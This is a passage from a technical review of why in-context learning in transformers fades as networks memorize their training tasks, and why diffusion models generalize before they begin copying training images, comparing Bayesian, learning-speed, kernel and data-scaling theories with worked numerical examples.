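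Carroll and colleagues also assumed that the smaller terms in the free energy formula cancel, but those terms matter most when n is small, which is when the network first adopts ridge. Both accounts assume two distinct solutions, whereas Turnbull and Simon regard the early general rule as an unfinished version of the memorizing one.

### Why ridge lasts when there are many tasks

The free energy formula implies that dMMSE must eventually replace ridge for any finite number of tasks. dMMSE always has the lower training loss, so as n grows, the difference in n × ℓ outweighs any difference in λ × log n. Yet ridge persisted in Carroll and colleagues' runs with at least 362 tasks, and they considered several possible reasons.

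The network may not have enough capacity to implement dMMSE accurately. A poor approximation might have a higher loss than ridge, and then nothing would favour it. Smaller networks did have slightly lower thresholds, which fits this idea. But the 362 tasks consist of only 2,896 numbers, and the network has 2.65 million weights, so it should be able to store them easily. Any limit would have to come from comparing all the tasks with the context.

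The runs may instead have been too short. If so, networks just above the threshold should have been about to stop behaving like ridge when training ended. The network trained on 362 tasks reached its lowest error on new tasks at step 28,300 of 150,000 and still behaved like ridge at the end, so a longer run would have to cause a change that the last 120,000 steps did not.

A third possibility is that the network loses its ability to change. In every run, the LLC declines at roughly the point when networks near the threshold would start to leave ridge. Hoogland and colleagues found that many weights in their smaller network collapsed towards zero during a similar decline, which could make further learning harder. Preventing the collapse and checking whether ridge then fades would test this directly. Finally, gradient descent may not follow the Bayesian trade-off here.

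Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that ridge is permanent above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues had reported that networks trained on enough tasks kept getting closer to ridge. In regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks got closer to both predictors, but approached the memorizing one faster. They infer that the networks would eventually move away from ridge, perhaps after very long training.

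The disagreement depends partly on the measure. Wurgaft and colleagues use a relative distance that is 0 at the generalizing predictor (ridge) and 1 at the memorizing one (dMMSE). In an invented case where the predictors are 0.4 apart, a network's distance from ridge might fall from 0.30 to 0.25 while its distance from dMMSE falls from 0.50 to 0.35. Its relative distance would rise from 0.25 to about 0.38, although it had moved closer to ridge. Both groups' measurements can therefore be correct. The later departure from ridge is an extrapolation.

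In runs with a constant learning rate, the relative distance also often levelled off before reaching 1, contrary to the Bayesian model. Lowering the rate during training helped in some cases, but the effect was fragile. In one regression setting, lowering the rate helped when it had risen to its maximum over the first 500 steps, but not when the rise took 5,000. Carroll and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after step 50,000, which could partly explain why their networks stayed at ridge.

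The Markov chain results give some support to a capacity limit. The upper threshold that Gibson and colleagues estimated implies that memorization would take infinitely long at a finite number of chains, whereas the free energy formula predicts a finite time. But the threshold comes from a different task, so it does not show that capacity also keeps regression networks at the ridge solution.

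## Explanations by learning speed and by underfitting

The Bayesian account compares finished solutions and leaves out how long gradient descent takes to build each one. Another group of theories holds that a network learns the general method first because that method takes less time to learn, and that memorization catches up later. These theories differ on whether memorization is a separate circuit or a later stage of the same learning.

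### Two circuits that learn at different speeds

Nguyen and Reddy worked out a simple version with two circuits in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*. Their training set has K fixed items, each a random list of 63 numbers labeled +1 or −1. A sequence shows 100 labeled items from this set, then repeats one of them without its label, which the network must supply. The network can copy the label from the context or recall it from training. A network with one attention layer and an MLP memorized the labels and never learned to use the context when K was far below about 10,000, but it did learn to use the context when K was far above that.

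To explain this threshold, they built a model in which the MLP sees only the final item and the attention head alone handles the context. Each produces a score for the label, and the model adds the two scores. The head has just two adjustable numbers. β sets how sharply attention focuses on the matching item, and w sets how strongly the label found there affects the answer. Early in training they change at the rates

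dw/dt = (c₁/N) × (e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N) × w × e^β

Here N is the number of items in the context, and c₁ is the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label. c₂ lies between 0 and 1 and also depends on the MLP. As either w or β grows, the other grows faster, so in-context learning appears abruptly after a long wait. Both growth rates are proportional to c₁, which starts at about 0.5 and falls towards 0 as the MLP memorizes. The head can therefore learn only from the errors the MLP still makes. If the MLP memorizes the list first, in-context learning never appears.

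If the MLP could not memorize anything, the head would take about N × √(2π) × e^(−β₀) to learn, where β₀ is the starting value of β. In-context learning appears if this time is shorter than the time the MLP needs to memorize the list. Nguyen and Reddy measured the memorization time by training MLPs alone and found that it grew in proportion to K^0.7. The MLPs could memorize lists of up to 50,000 items, so limited capacity does not explain why the network generalized on lists of more than 10,000.

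Together, the two times imply that the threshold grows as N^(1/0.7), or N^1.43. The measured exponent in the original network was 1.41, so doubling the context length raised the threshold about 2.7 times. The wait also depends exponentially on β₀, so small differences in the starting weights matter greatly near the threshold. In about 250 runs there, networks either learned to use the context fairly early or never did.

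A less obvious prediction was that an uneven mix of labels helps the network learn in context. When the context contains more +1 labels than −1 labels, the repeated item is slightly more likely to be labeled +1, and this weak clue pushes w in the right direction. When the researchers put exactly 50 of each label in every sequence, many more runs failed to learn in context.

Once the head has learned its task, the loss is approximately

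c₃ × e^(−w) + λw²/2

where c₃ starts at 1 and shrinks as the MLP memorizes, and λ is the strength of a weight penalty on w. Without a penalty, w keeps growing and in-context learning lasts, even as the MLP goes on memorizing. With one, w settles where the two terms balance, at w × e^w = c₃/λ. The next table applies this to λ = 0.001.

| MLP's remaining error (c₃) | w | Probability of the correct label from the context alone |
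|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.39 | 97% |
| 0.01 | 1.75 | 85% |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 64% |

As the MLP takes over, the context's contribution lowers the loss too little to offset its penalty, and w shrinks. The MLP's score on an unfamiliar item is arbitrary, and once w is small, it can easily override the context. The decline is slow because the factor e^(−w) also slows the MLP's memorization. At w = 5.25, the MLP memorizes about 190 times more slowly than it would without the head.

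### A gate that switches class by class

Bryan Chan, Xinyi Chen and colleagues, in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, did not need a penalty to explain the fading. (This is a different Chan from the one who led the 2022 image experiments.) Their model combines two predictors:

prediction = α × g + (1 − α) × h

The in-weights predictor g stores an answer for each query and ignores the context. The in-context predictor h averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to items that resemble the query. For each input, the gate α is 1 if g's expected error on new data is no higher than h's, and 0 otherwise.

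The loss of g falls as it is trained on more examples of a query. After N_x examples, with C possible labels, it exceeds the best achievable loss by roughly ((C − 1)/2) × log(N_x)/N_x. The loss of h has a floor that more data cannot lower, because some attention always goes to irrelevant labels. This floor rises with the number of irrelevant labels in the context.

In one of the paper's examples, the context has eight items, there are ten labels, and a query has its usual label 99.9 per cent of the time. The loss of h cannot fall below about 0.03 with one irrelevant label in the context, or 0.13 with four, while the loss of g can approach 0.01. Ignoring smaller terms, g achieves a lower loss than h after roughly 1,900 examples of the query with one irrelevant label, and 200 with four. Common classes reach that number earlier in training than rare ones, so the gate switches at different times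 for different classes.

A network's loss on an example it has not yet trained on estimates its error on new data. Bryan Chan and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient methods can use these losses to learn a gate almost as good as the best one in hindsight. The proof does not account for what it takes to learn h, so it does not explain why a network acquires the in-context predictor early.

They tested the model with a two-layer transformer and ten classes, five of which supplied 90 per cent of the data. Each context held one labeled example, which belonged to the query's class in 90 per cent of sequences. To see whether a network used the context or what it had memorized, they shifted the labels at test time so that the two gave different answers. With more training data, networks stopped using the context, first for the common classes and later for the rare ones. Doubling the noise in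 the items made memorization harder, and in-context learning then persisted at every amount of training data. With 95 rare classes instead of five, in-context learning lasted longer but still faded.

Each of these networks trained for 50,000 updates on a dataset of a different size, from 64 to about a million examples. The results therefore show the effect of more data, which may differ from what happens later in a single run.

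The researchers also fine-tuned Gemini Nano, a Google language model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where a person lives. When a prompt stated a different city, the fine-tuned model sometimes answered with the memorized city, while the original model always used the one in the prompt. But fine-tuning changes the training data, so this resembles forgetting more than an ability fading within a single training run.

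The gate also does not determine what happens in the image-label case that Singh and colleagues studied in 2023, where both strategies can in theory reach the same loss. Bryan Chan and colleagues found examples of this kind in which in-context learning lasted or coexisted with memorization.

### Memorization as a later stage of the same function

Turnbull and Simon used kernel regression, which predicts an output from the outputs of similar training inputs, using a fixed formula for similarity. This method can't develop new internal features, so it has no circuits that could compete. It still learned the regression task of Raventós and colleagues in the usual order, with the general rule first and then memorization.

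The explanation relies on the known fact that kernel regression needs far less data to learn some components of a function than others. With the similarity formulas that Turnbull and Simon consider, it learns simple polynomials before complicated ones, so they split the memorizing solution (dMMSE) into polynomials of the numbers in the context. A polynomial's degree is the most of these numbers that it multiplies together in any one term.

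The earlier case with one example at x = 1 shows why the simple part generalizes. The known slopes are +1 and −1, and the noise variance is 0.125. The memorizing estimate, plotted against the observed output y, is an S-shaped curve that is close to −1 or +1 for most outputs. The straight line that best fits this curve on the training data is y/1.125, which is also the ridge estimate. The two match because the best line depends only on the mean and variance of the slopes, which are 0 and 1 both for the known slopes and for the normal distribution that ridge regression assumes. A learner that has learned the line but not yet the curve's bends therefore estimates a slope of 0.27 for an output of 0.3, which is near the true slope. After learning the bends, it estimates 0.98.

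In the full task, a context has L examples and each task has d numbers. Only polynomials of odd degree contribute to the memorizing solution. The degree-1 part multiplies the new input by the average training task, μ. The degree-3 part adds a rough estimate of the current task by multiplying each example's input by its output and summing the results. Together they give the estimate

t̂ ≈ μ + d/(L + d + 1) × (y₁x₁ + … + y_L x_L − (L/d) × μ)

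For both new and old tasks, this estimate moves on average L/(L + d + 1) of the way from the average training task to the true one. This fraction is 54 per cent for L = 7 and d = 5, and it approaches 100 per cent as the context gets longer. Most parts of degree 5 and above depend on finer statistics of the training tasks, such as their skewness (how lopsided the set is) and kurtosis (roughly, how heavy its tails are). A normal distribution has no such extra structure, so the general rule largely lacks these parts.

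Turnbull and Simon followed the sequence in an example with d = 5, L = 7 and 16 training tasks. In the first phase, the kernel learns the average task and predicts from it regardless of the context. In the second, it learns the degree-3 part, and its error on new tasks falls towards that of ridge regression. In the third, the higher-degree parts pull each estimate towards the nearest training task, and the error on new tasks rises to that of dMMSE.

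The kernel experiments stop at about 50,000 sequences and only the theoretical curves continue, to 10¹², so the third phase in this example was calculated, not observed. To observe it, the researchers used a two-layer network with a frozen random first layer, which behaves much like a kernel but can train on far more data. With d = 4 and L = 5, the network's error on new tasks fell between about 10⁵ and 10⁶ sequences, as it learned the degree-3 part, and began to rise again after about 10⁷. The researchers also chose a similarity formula that leaves out many useless polynomials, because a standard one would have needed even more data.

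If finer statistics drive memorization, the number of tasks should matter only indirectly. A larger random set looks more like the normal distribution it came from, but a small set can be chosen to match that distribution's mean and variance. Turnbull and Simon chose four such tasks with d = 3. A network with a frozen first layer learned to handle new tasks almost perfectly and did not memorize the four in up to a billion sequences. The theory implies that it eventually would.

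They then tested the idea on 12-layer transformers, which can develop circuits. Every network trained on 256 tasks with d = 8 and L = 16, and every set of tasks had the same mean and variance. One set consisted of ordinary random draws. Another was symmetric, which removes skewness, and had its excess kurtosis cut to 30 per cent of the original value. A third was symmetric with no excess kurtosis. All the networks initially approached ridge regression. The network trained on ordinary tasks was the first to memorize, the one trained on tasks with reduced kurtosis memorized later, and the one trained on tasks with no excess kurtosis still generalized at the end of training.

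The second and third sets give the clearest comparison, because the first also differs from them in skewness. The three runs show that the number of tasks is not enough to predict when a transformer's in-context learning fades. They do not show that the transformers learned polynomials in the order that kernels do, since some task sets might also be harder to memorize for a network with competing circuits.

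### How much data each solution needs

In *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) calculated how much data each solution should need to appear. Their task is the balls-and-urns problem with topics in place of urns and tokens in place of balls. Each training document picks one of D topics, which sets the probabilities of K possible tokens, and draws T tokens from it. The two ideal predictors are the same as in the balls-and-urns problem, though Cagnetta and Christensen call the memorizing one specialised.

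To memorize, a learner must estimate about D × K probabilities. With N documents, its loss exceeds the minimum by about DK/(2NT), so memorization should take hold once the corpus has more tokens than there are probabilities, at about

N_spec = DK/T

The general rule is much simpler. It is a linear function of the counts with about K² coefficients, however many topics there are. A learner benefits from it once the cost of estimating those coefficients falls below G, the average reduction in loss compared with guessing every token equally often. This gives

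N_icl = K²/(2TG)

In their main example, K is 32, D is 512, T is 128 and G is about 0.23. The general rule should then appear at about 17 documents and give way to memorization at about 128. Doubling D, the number of topics, raises the second figure to 256 and leaves the first unchanged, so the window between them widens roughly in proportion to D. The window exists only if D is well above K/(2G), which is about 70 topics here.

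One-layer transformers matched both scales without any fitted parameters, whereas the Bayesian model needed three. When the researchers plotted loss against tokens per probability, NT/(DK), loss on new topics rose at the same point for different values of K and D. They had searched for the best network size and training settings, so the match applies to well-tuned networks. Each point on the plot is a separate training run on a corpus of a different size, as in the experiments of Bryan Chan and colleagues.

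Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that in-context learning must fade as the corpus grows unless something limits the learner, such as its number of parameters or training budget. They also object to calling the later solution "memorizing", because the network stores the topics and not the documents.

An order of learning doesn't produce a rise and fall on its own. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solved the training of a single attention layer without softmax exactly. From a start at zero, and along suitably chosen directions, each combination of weights follows

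z(t) = z_final × (1 − e^(−Λt))

where Λ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Steep directions therefore settle first and flat ones last. The researchers used tasks of 10 numbers and contexts of 100 examples. With 100 training prompts, each with its own task, error on new tasks fell steadily. With 10 prompts, the network's 110 relevant weights fitted the training data almost perfectly, and error on new tasks rose.

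No ability appears and then fades in either case. A linear layer like this cannot represent dMMSE, so, as Turnbull and Simon point out, such models can't show a transition to it. Bai and Huang's result with 10 prompts is closer to ordinary overfitting, because each task occurs in only one prompt.

### Observations that separate the theories

The theories differ in what they require and in the effects they predict from more data, a weight penalty or a larger network. Some entries in the table are derived from a theory's equations and have not been tested directly.

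| Theory | What it needs | More tasks or classes | Weight penalty | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Reddy | Two independent circuits | Memorization takes longer, as K^0.7 | Causes fading if it acts on the attention head | Raises the threshold if the MLP memorizes faster |
| Bryan Chan and colleagues | Two predictors and a gate | Each class switches later | No role | No role |
| Bayesian account | Two solutions and a complexity penalty | Longer wait | Not in the formula | Weaker complexity penalty, so earlier memorization |
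| Turnbull and Simon | An order of learning | Later memorization, because the tasks look more normal | Should hold back the high-degree parts | No role |
| Cagnetta and Christensen | Enough tokens to estimate every topic | Window widens in proportion to D | Can keep the network in the window | Removes a limit that could prevent fading |

A weight penalty cannot be the general cause of fading, because Carroll and colleagues' regression networks lost the ridge solution without one. This is compatible with Nguyen and Reddy's results because the tasks differ. In regression, memorization always has the lower loss. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, copying the label works perfectly, so memorization has no advantage unless the head's weights are penalized. A network that lost in-context learning on such a task without a penalty would contradict their model.

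Their assumption of independent circuits also conflicts with the two-layer image network, whose strategies share a second layer. If the circuits competed only through the loss, blocking in-context learning should have made the lasting strategy develop much faster, but when Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues blocked it, that strategy developed on almost the same schedule. The comparison is imperfect because their network has no MLP and its lasting strategy is the hybrid one (CIWL).

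The variation between random seeds favours the explanation that the methods race each other. The formulas of Turnbull and Simon and of Cagnetta and Christensen predict a typical outcome for a given dataset. Yet near the threshold, some of Nguyen and Reddy's networks learned to use the context and others never did, even though they were trained on identical data. Gibson and colleagues found the same split with Markov chains. They also raised their lower threshold by slowing the training of one circuit, without changing the data or the architecture. This evidence concerns whether the general method appears, and does not explain why it later fades.

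The transformer test with altered kurtosis provides direct evidence about fading. Theories that consider only the number of tasks predict the same timing for all three sets. The Bayesian account could fit the result if memorizing the balanced tasks reduced loss less or required a more complex solution. Turnbull and Simon found that the ideal memorizing solutions for the three sets performed almost equally on new tasks, but they did not measure the complexity of the networks' solutions.

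Kernel regression, however, has no counterpart to the sudden formation of an induction head. Gibson and colleagues attribute the suddenness to the shape of the loss. Weak regularities in the data slowly push the network across a nearly flat region, until the softmax in the attention heads makes the loss drop steeply. To explain why random seeds split near the lower threshold, they use a gate similar to the one in Bryan Chan and colleagues' model. The gate shifts towards whichever circuit currently predicts better, and the other circuit then receives weaker updates. A circuit that predicts slightly better early on can therefore take over completely, even if the other would have been better in the end.

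They combine this race with a limit on capacity. Learning speed determines which circuit forms first, but memorization can replace the general method only if the network has enough capacity. They see the same pattern in diffusion models. In their reduced model of the memorizing circuit, the number of chains it could usefully memorize grew roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, until the vector had about 100 numbers, enough to hold a whole transition matrix. A wider network could therefore lose the general rule at a level of diversity where a narrower one keeps it.

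## Diffusion models that generalize first and memorize later

When a diffusion model trains for too long on a limited dataset, it gradually shifts from generating new images to copying its training images. Researchers can observe this change by comparing each generated image with every training image.

### How a diffusion model learns to remove noise

Each training step adds random noise to the pixels of some training images. The noise ranges from barely visible to so strong that almost nothing of the image remains. The network receives a noisy image and its noise level and predicts the noise, and the loss is the average squared error of that prediction. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, removes a small part of the noise it predicts, and repeats this at lower and lower noise levels until the image is clean.

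Predicting the noise is equivalent to guessing the clean image underneath. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, and the guess with the lowest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each one is. The training loss treats only the n training images x₁ to x_n as possible, so the best guess for a noisy image z is

x̂ = w₁x₁ + … + w_n x_n, where w_i is proportional to exp(−‖z − x_i‖² / 2σ²)

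Here ‖z − x_i‖² is the squared difference between the two images, summed over pixels, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and the weights add up to 1. Many models also shrink the image as they add noise, which the formula omits. The formula has the same form as dMMSE, the memorizing predictor for regression, with training images in place of known tasks.

Suppose an image is a single pixel whose brightness is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The training set contains two images, with brightness 0.2 and 0.8, and the noisy pixel has the value 0.4.

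| Noise (σ) | Weight of 0.2 | Weight of 0.8 | Best guess for the training set | Best guess for all possible images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

With strong noise, the best guess of the clean image based on the training set is nearly the same as the best guess based on the full distribution of images. As the noise gets weaker, the guess based on the training set becomes the nearest training image. Generation always ends with weak noise, so a network that minimized its training loss exactly could only output training images.

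Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, contrast diffusion models with classifiers, which can fit every training label and still do well on new inputs. A diffusion model can produce something new only if it falls short of the minimum of its loss.

### When good images and copies appear

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured how long a network trains before it starts to memorize its training images. They trained on between 128 and 32,768 celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset, reduced to 32 × 32 greyscale pixels. The main network was a U-Net (a common image-processing design) with 4 million weights. At 40 points in each run, they generated 10,000 images and scored them with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images.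 A lower FID is better.

A generated image counted as a copy if its distance from the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance from the second nearest. An image that only resembles faces in general is about equally far from both. Other thresholds gave the same scaling.

Good images appeared after about 100,000 steps (τ_gen), whatever the size of the training set. Copies of training images began to appear only after about 300 × n steps (τ_mem), where n is the number of training images. The model generalizes between these two times. With 1,024 training images, none of the generated images were copies at step 190,000, but 47.2 per cent were at step 1.62 million.

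The losses showed the same split. At a low noise level, the training loss and the loss on held-out images first fell together, then the held-out loss rose while the training loss kept falling. The rise began somewhat before copies appeared, and its timing was also proportional to n.

Doubling the network's width roughly halved both τ_gen and τ_mem, so the smallest training set that leaves a gap between them hardly changed across networks of 1 to 16 million weights. For the main network, that size is about 330 images, where 300 × n equals 100,000. With fewer images, copying starts before the model produces good images.

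### Ten times the data

The next table applies these rates to two training set sizes within the range that Bonnaire and colleagues tested. Each step used 512 images, so the number of passes over the data is 512 times the number of steps, divided by n.

| Training images | Good images from step | Copies from step | Passes when good images appear | Passes when copies appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 51,200 | 153,600 |
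| 10,000 | 100,000 | 3,000,000 | 5,120 | 153,600 |

When the training set is ten times larger, the model starts copying training examples after ten times as many steps, and the period in which it generalizes grows from 200,000 steps to 2.9 million. At a fixed batch size, copying therefore starts after the same number of passes through the data.

Bonnaire and colleagues reject the idea that a network starts to copy an image after seeing it a certain number of times, even though this would explain the constant number of passes. In a control experiment with 128 to 512 images, they used the whole training set at every step, so each image appeared once per step. If repetition determined when copying began, it would have begun at the same step for every set size, but it began later in proportion to n.

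Marion and Wu found the opposite on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. They varied the batch size from 16 to 128 images and found that the number of steps before memorization began was inversely proportional to it. For the 10,000 images in the table, a batch size of 1,024 would move the onset to 1.5 million steps if they are right, and leave it at 3 million if batch size has no effect.

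The experiments differ in optimizer, network and training set size, which may explain the conflict. Some plots show that runs with different training sets line up when plotted against passes through the data, but this does not settle the conflict, because both accounts predict it at a fixed batch size.

### Why the memorizing part takes longer

Bonnaire and colleagues explained the two times with a two-layer network simple enough to analyse exactly. The data are drawn from a normal distribution in d dimensions. The first layer computes p random features and stays frozen, so only the second layer learns. As in the attention layer that Bai and Huang solved, gradient descent learns different directions at different rates. Here the rate is proportional to the direction's eigenvalue, which measures how much the features vary along it, so a direction with a tenth of the eigenvalue takes ten times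 as long to learn.

When p is much larger than n and n is much larger than d, the p directions form three groups. About d directions have large eigenvalues that do not depend on n, and learning them gives a good denoiser for the whole distribution. About n directions have much smaller eigenvalues, and learning them makes the network fit its particular training points. The rest affect neither the training loss nor the test loss.

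The smallest eigenvalue in the group responsible for memorization is approximately

λ_min ≈ s² + v² × p/n

where s and v depend on the noise level and the type of neuron. The time to memorize is proportional to (p/d)/λ_min. When the second term is much larger than the first, p cancels and the time is proportional to n. The theory therefore reproduces the delay with more data, though the cancellation leaves out the earlier onset that Bonnaire and colleagues saw in wider U-Nets.

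If n exceeds p, the network has too few weights to fit the training points individually, so it never copies them, however long it trains. Bonnaire and colleagues summarize the results in a diagram of training set size against network size, which has three regions. With small training sets, the model copies as soon as its images are good. With very large ones, it cannot copy. In between, it generalizes if training stops in time, and this middle region shrinks as training gets longer.

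*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) independently derived the same law using kernel regression, which also reproduces the rise and fall of in-context regression. With weak noise, the noisy training data forms a separate cluster around each of the P training images, and each cluster holds 1/P of the probability. Memorizing an image means learning a small pattern that pulls nearby points towards that image. The pattern matters only within one cluster, so its eigenvalue is proportional to 1/P, and the time to learn it is at least proportional to P. The proof gives only this lower bound, but small networks trained at a single noise level followed the predicted scaling.

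### Text, grammars and the phase diagram

Favero and colleagues tested the law on four kinds of model, most of them far larger than the U-Nets above.

| Model | Data | Training set | Measure of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| iDDPM, about 500 million weights | CIFAR-10 photographs | 2,048 to 16,384 images | Distance to nearest image under a third of distance to second nearest |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, fine-tuned | Captioned web images | Sets of different sizes, including 8,192 images | Similarity to the nearest training image in a copy-detection network |
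| MD4, about 165 million weights | Wikipedia text | 64 to 1,024 passages of 256 characters | Share of characters that match the nearest training passage |
| D3PM, 400 to 700 million weights | Strings from an artificial grammar | 256 to 16,384 strings | Match with the nearest training string |

MD4 and D3PM work on symbols instead of pixels. MD4 hides characters and learns to restore them, and D3PM replaces symbols at random and learns to undo the changes.

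The researchers measured generalization by the loss on held-out data and, for CIFAR-10, also by FID. In all four cases, the training and held-out losses fell together, then separated at a step roughly proportional to the size of the training set. The CIFAR-10 model trained on 16,384 images reached its best FID, 5.4, at about that step and produced no copies then. By the end of training, the share of copies ranged from 1 per cent for the largest set to 100 per cent for the smaller ones.

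Favero and colleagues fitted the law to runs with at most 2,048 images, and their fit predicted the onset for 16,384 images to within 12 per cent.

A further test, which did not depend on a definition of copying, compared two models trained on separate sets of 2,048 CelebA faces by generating images from both with the same starting noise. Before memorization began, the two models produced nearly identical faces despite having no training images in common, so they had learned about faces in general. Afterward, their outputs diverged, each model's moving closer to its own training set.

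These early faces were not always coherent, and the results with the grammar show why. Each symbol in the grammar expands into a short string of lower-level symbols, which expand in turn. Earlier work had shown that a model needs about v × m^(L+1) examples to learn all the rules, where v is the number of symbols, m the number of expansions per symbol and L the number of levels. For v = 16, m = 4 and L = 3, this is 4,096. A model trained on 256 strings produced valid strings only by copying its training data. A model trained on 16,384 strings produced new valid strings well before it began to copy.

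On a deeper grammar that takes about 10,000 examples to learn, a model trained on 1,024 learned the lower levels but never the top ones. It generated strings that were locally correct but globally wrong until it started copying its training examples.

Favero and colleagues draw a phase diagram from this, with training time on one axis and training set size on the other. Every model starts by generalizing partially. If the training set is large enough for the model to learn all the rules, it moves on to full generalization after a time that depends on the grammar, and then to memorization after a time proportional to the size of the set. If the set is too small, the model goes straight from partial generalization to memorization. Stopping training early keeps such a model from copying its training data, but the model still lacks some of the rules.

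Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, varied the difficulty of the rule separately. Their images were 36 black or white pixels divided into groups of G pixels, and each group had to obey an even-odd rule, which is harder when G is larger. With 4,096 training images, the network learned the rule after roughly 1,000 steps for G = 2, 10,000 for G = 3 and 100,000 for G = 4. It began copying training images after about 35 × n^1.14 steps, where n is the number of training images, or some 460,000 steps here. This hardly depended on G.

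At G = 6, learning the rule took about as long as memorizing the images. Networks trained on 1,024 or 2,048 images memorized them without learning the rule, while networks trained on 4,000 or more learned it. At G = 9 and above, no network learned the rule within a million steps.

With an exponent of 1.14, ten times as much training data makes copying start about 14 times later, so the law is only approximately linear here. Nearly every valid group in the new images had already occurred in a training image, so the novelty lay in how the groups were combined.

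### Other reasons why diffusion models do not copy

Large image generators mostly produce new pictures, and researchers had proposed several explanations before the time scales became known. Marion and Wu weigh these explanations in a position paper that includes their own training runs on CIFAR-10, with 2,048 to 16,384 images and networks of 3 to 201 million weights.

One explanation is that a model generalizes because it has too few weights to store its training set. This must be true for some combinations of data and network, and Bonnaire and colleagues include it in their diagram. But the networks that Favero and colleagues trained could store their smaller training sets completely and still generalized first. Marion and Wu found that larger networks began to memorize sooner but produced better images at their best point. Neither result fits an explanation based only on the ratio of weights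 to images.

**Large learning rates.** Gradient descent with a large step size cannot settle in a sharp minimum, where the loss rises steeply in at least one direction, because its steps overshoot in that direction. The memorizing solution is usually sharp, so a large enough learning rate should keep the network out of it. Marion and Wu helped develop this theory, and their test supports it only in part. Raising the learning rate improved the best images and made memorization begin earlier, though not as early as the larger steps alone would have made it. But the network still memorized, even at learning rates close to the point where training breaks down. The improvement also occurred in the middle of training, whereas the theory describes the solution that training ends at.

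**A bias in the loss.** Real images occupy a small region of all possible pixel arrangements. According to proofs that Marion and Wu cite, a model trained to remove noise learns the shape of this region before the exact probability of each image within it, which would favour plausible new images early in training. Marion and Wu did not test this explanation.

U-Nets process small patches of an image in the same way everywhere, and this architectural bias favours recombining local details over storing whole pictures. Marion and Wu kept the architecture fixed because controlled comparisons are difficult, so their experiments do not test the effect of this bias.

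They conclude that early stopping, together with the linear law, largely explains why large models do not copy. The arithmetic is persuasive. At 300 steps per image, a model trained on a million images would need 300 million steps before it began copying. Bonnaire and colleagues needed about 50 hours on two GPUs for 2 million steps, so the run would take more than ten months even with their small network. However, the estimate extends a law measured on tens of thousands of images to sets many times larger.

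The linear law also explains only why copies are absent. A long delay before memorization does not by itself make the images good, since a model that outputs pure noise never copies either. Image quality may depend most on the loss and the architecture, and Marion and Wu argue that research should now turn to what the network learns before memorization begins.

That quality is hard to measure. In their runs, FID was nearly the same whether it was computed against the test images or the training images, even after the model had begun to copy them. It also improved, worsened and improved again in the middle of training. They could not explain this pattern and did not see it in similar experiments on ImageNet, a larger image collection.

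### Optimizers and duplicated images

Memorization is delayed because gradient descent is slow in directions with small eigenvalues, and some optimizers remove that slowness. Bonnaire and colleagues found the usual scaling with Adam, a common optimizer, on synthetic data, though both generalization and memorization began much sooner. Muon, a newer optimizer, rescales each update so that it has about the same size in every direction. In *Controlling Polar Exposure to Delay Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Wang, Wang and Cai (2026) compared Muon with plain gradient descent in a random-features model. With 64 dimensions and n training examples, the onset of memorization grew as about n^1.0 with gradient descent and n^0.2 with Muon, so ten times the data delayed memorization under Muon by a factor of only about 1.6. With 16 dimensions, the exponent for Muon was about 0.6.

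One proposed method starts training with Muon and gradually returns to ordinary updates once the images reach a set quality. With 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, this made the useful period 8.3 times as long as with Muon alone. The images were poor, with an FID of about 76, so it is still unclear whether the result holds for generators of the quality people use.

The onset of memorization can also be harder to detect than the early experiments suggested. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the loss on held-out images fell throughout training for every size of training set, even where the model had begun to copy training images. Bonnaire and colleagues saw this loss rise, but they measured it at one low noise level, where the best predictions for the training set differ from the best predictions for the full range of images. Averaging over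 all noise levels could hide the rise, although Favero and colleagues did see one in their overall loss.

The largest exception to the law is images that appear many times in the training data. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that early studies found text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion reproduce a non-trivial part of their training data, despite its enormous size. Duplicates are a likely explanation, because an image that appears 100 times has 100 times the weight in the loss of an image that appears once. By the kernel argument, the network should therefore memorize it about 100 times sooner.

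*From Modes to Memories* (2026) describes a direct test in which researchers trained a model with 50 million weights on the full CIFAR-10 training set for 500,000 steps, with 64 of the images repeated between 2 and 800 times. The repeated images made up about a fifth of the enlarged set, but a third of the generated images (16,605 of 50,000) were copies of them. On a measure computed for each image, images that appeared once were almost indistinguishable from images the model had never trained on, while those repeated 8 times or more scored at least seven times higher. In a model trained without the duplicates, the same 64 images did not stand out in this way.

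*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) reports the same division on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where a single model memorized duplicated images and generalized on the rest. A model can therefore have begun to memorize some images while it is still far from memorizing others, and researchers can't tell which from the size of the whole training set. The usual copy test can also miss these cases. If an image appears twice in the training set, its nearest and second-nearest matches are equally close, so the ratio of their distances never falls below a third unless researchers remove duplicates first.

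Images without duplicates are also memorized at different times. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) recorded the step at which each training example first appeared in the output of models trained on a grammar like that of Favero and colleagues. On average, common examples appeared earlier than rare ones, and models that had memorized part of their training data overproduced fragments built from the most frequent rules. A checkpoint saved shortly after memorization begins may therefore produce few exact copies but already have less varied output.

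## Grokking and late losses of generalization

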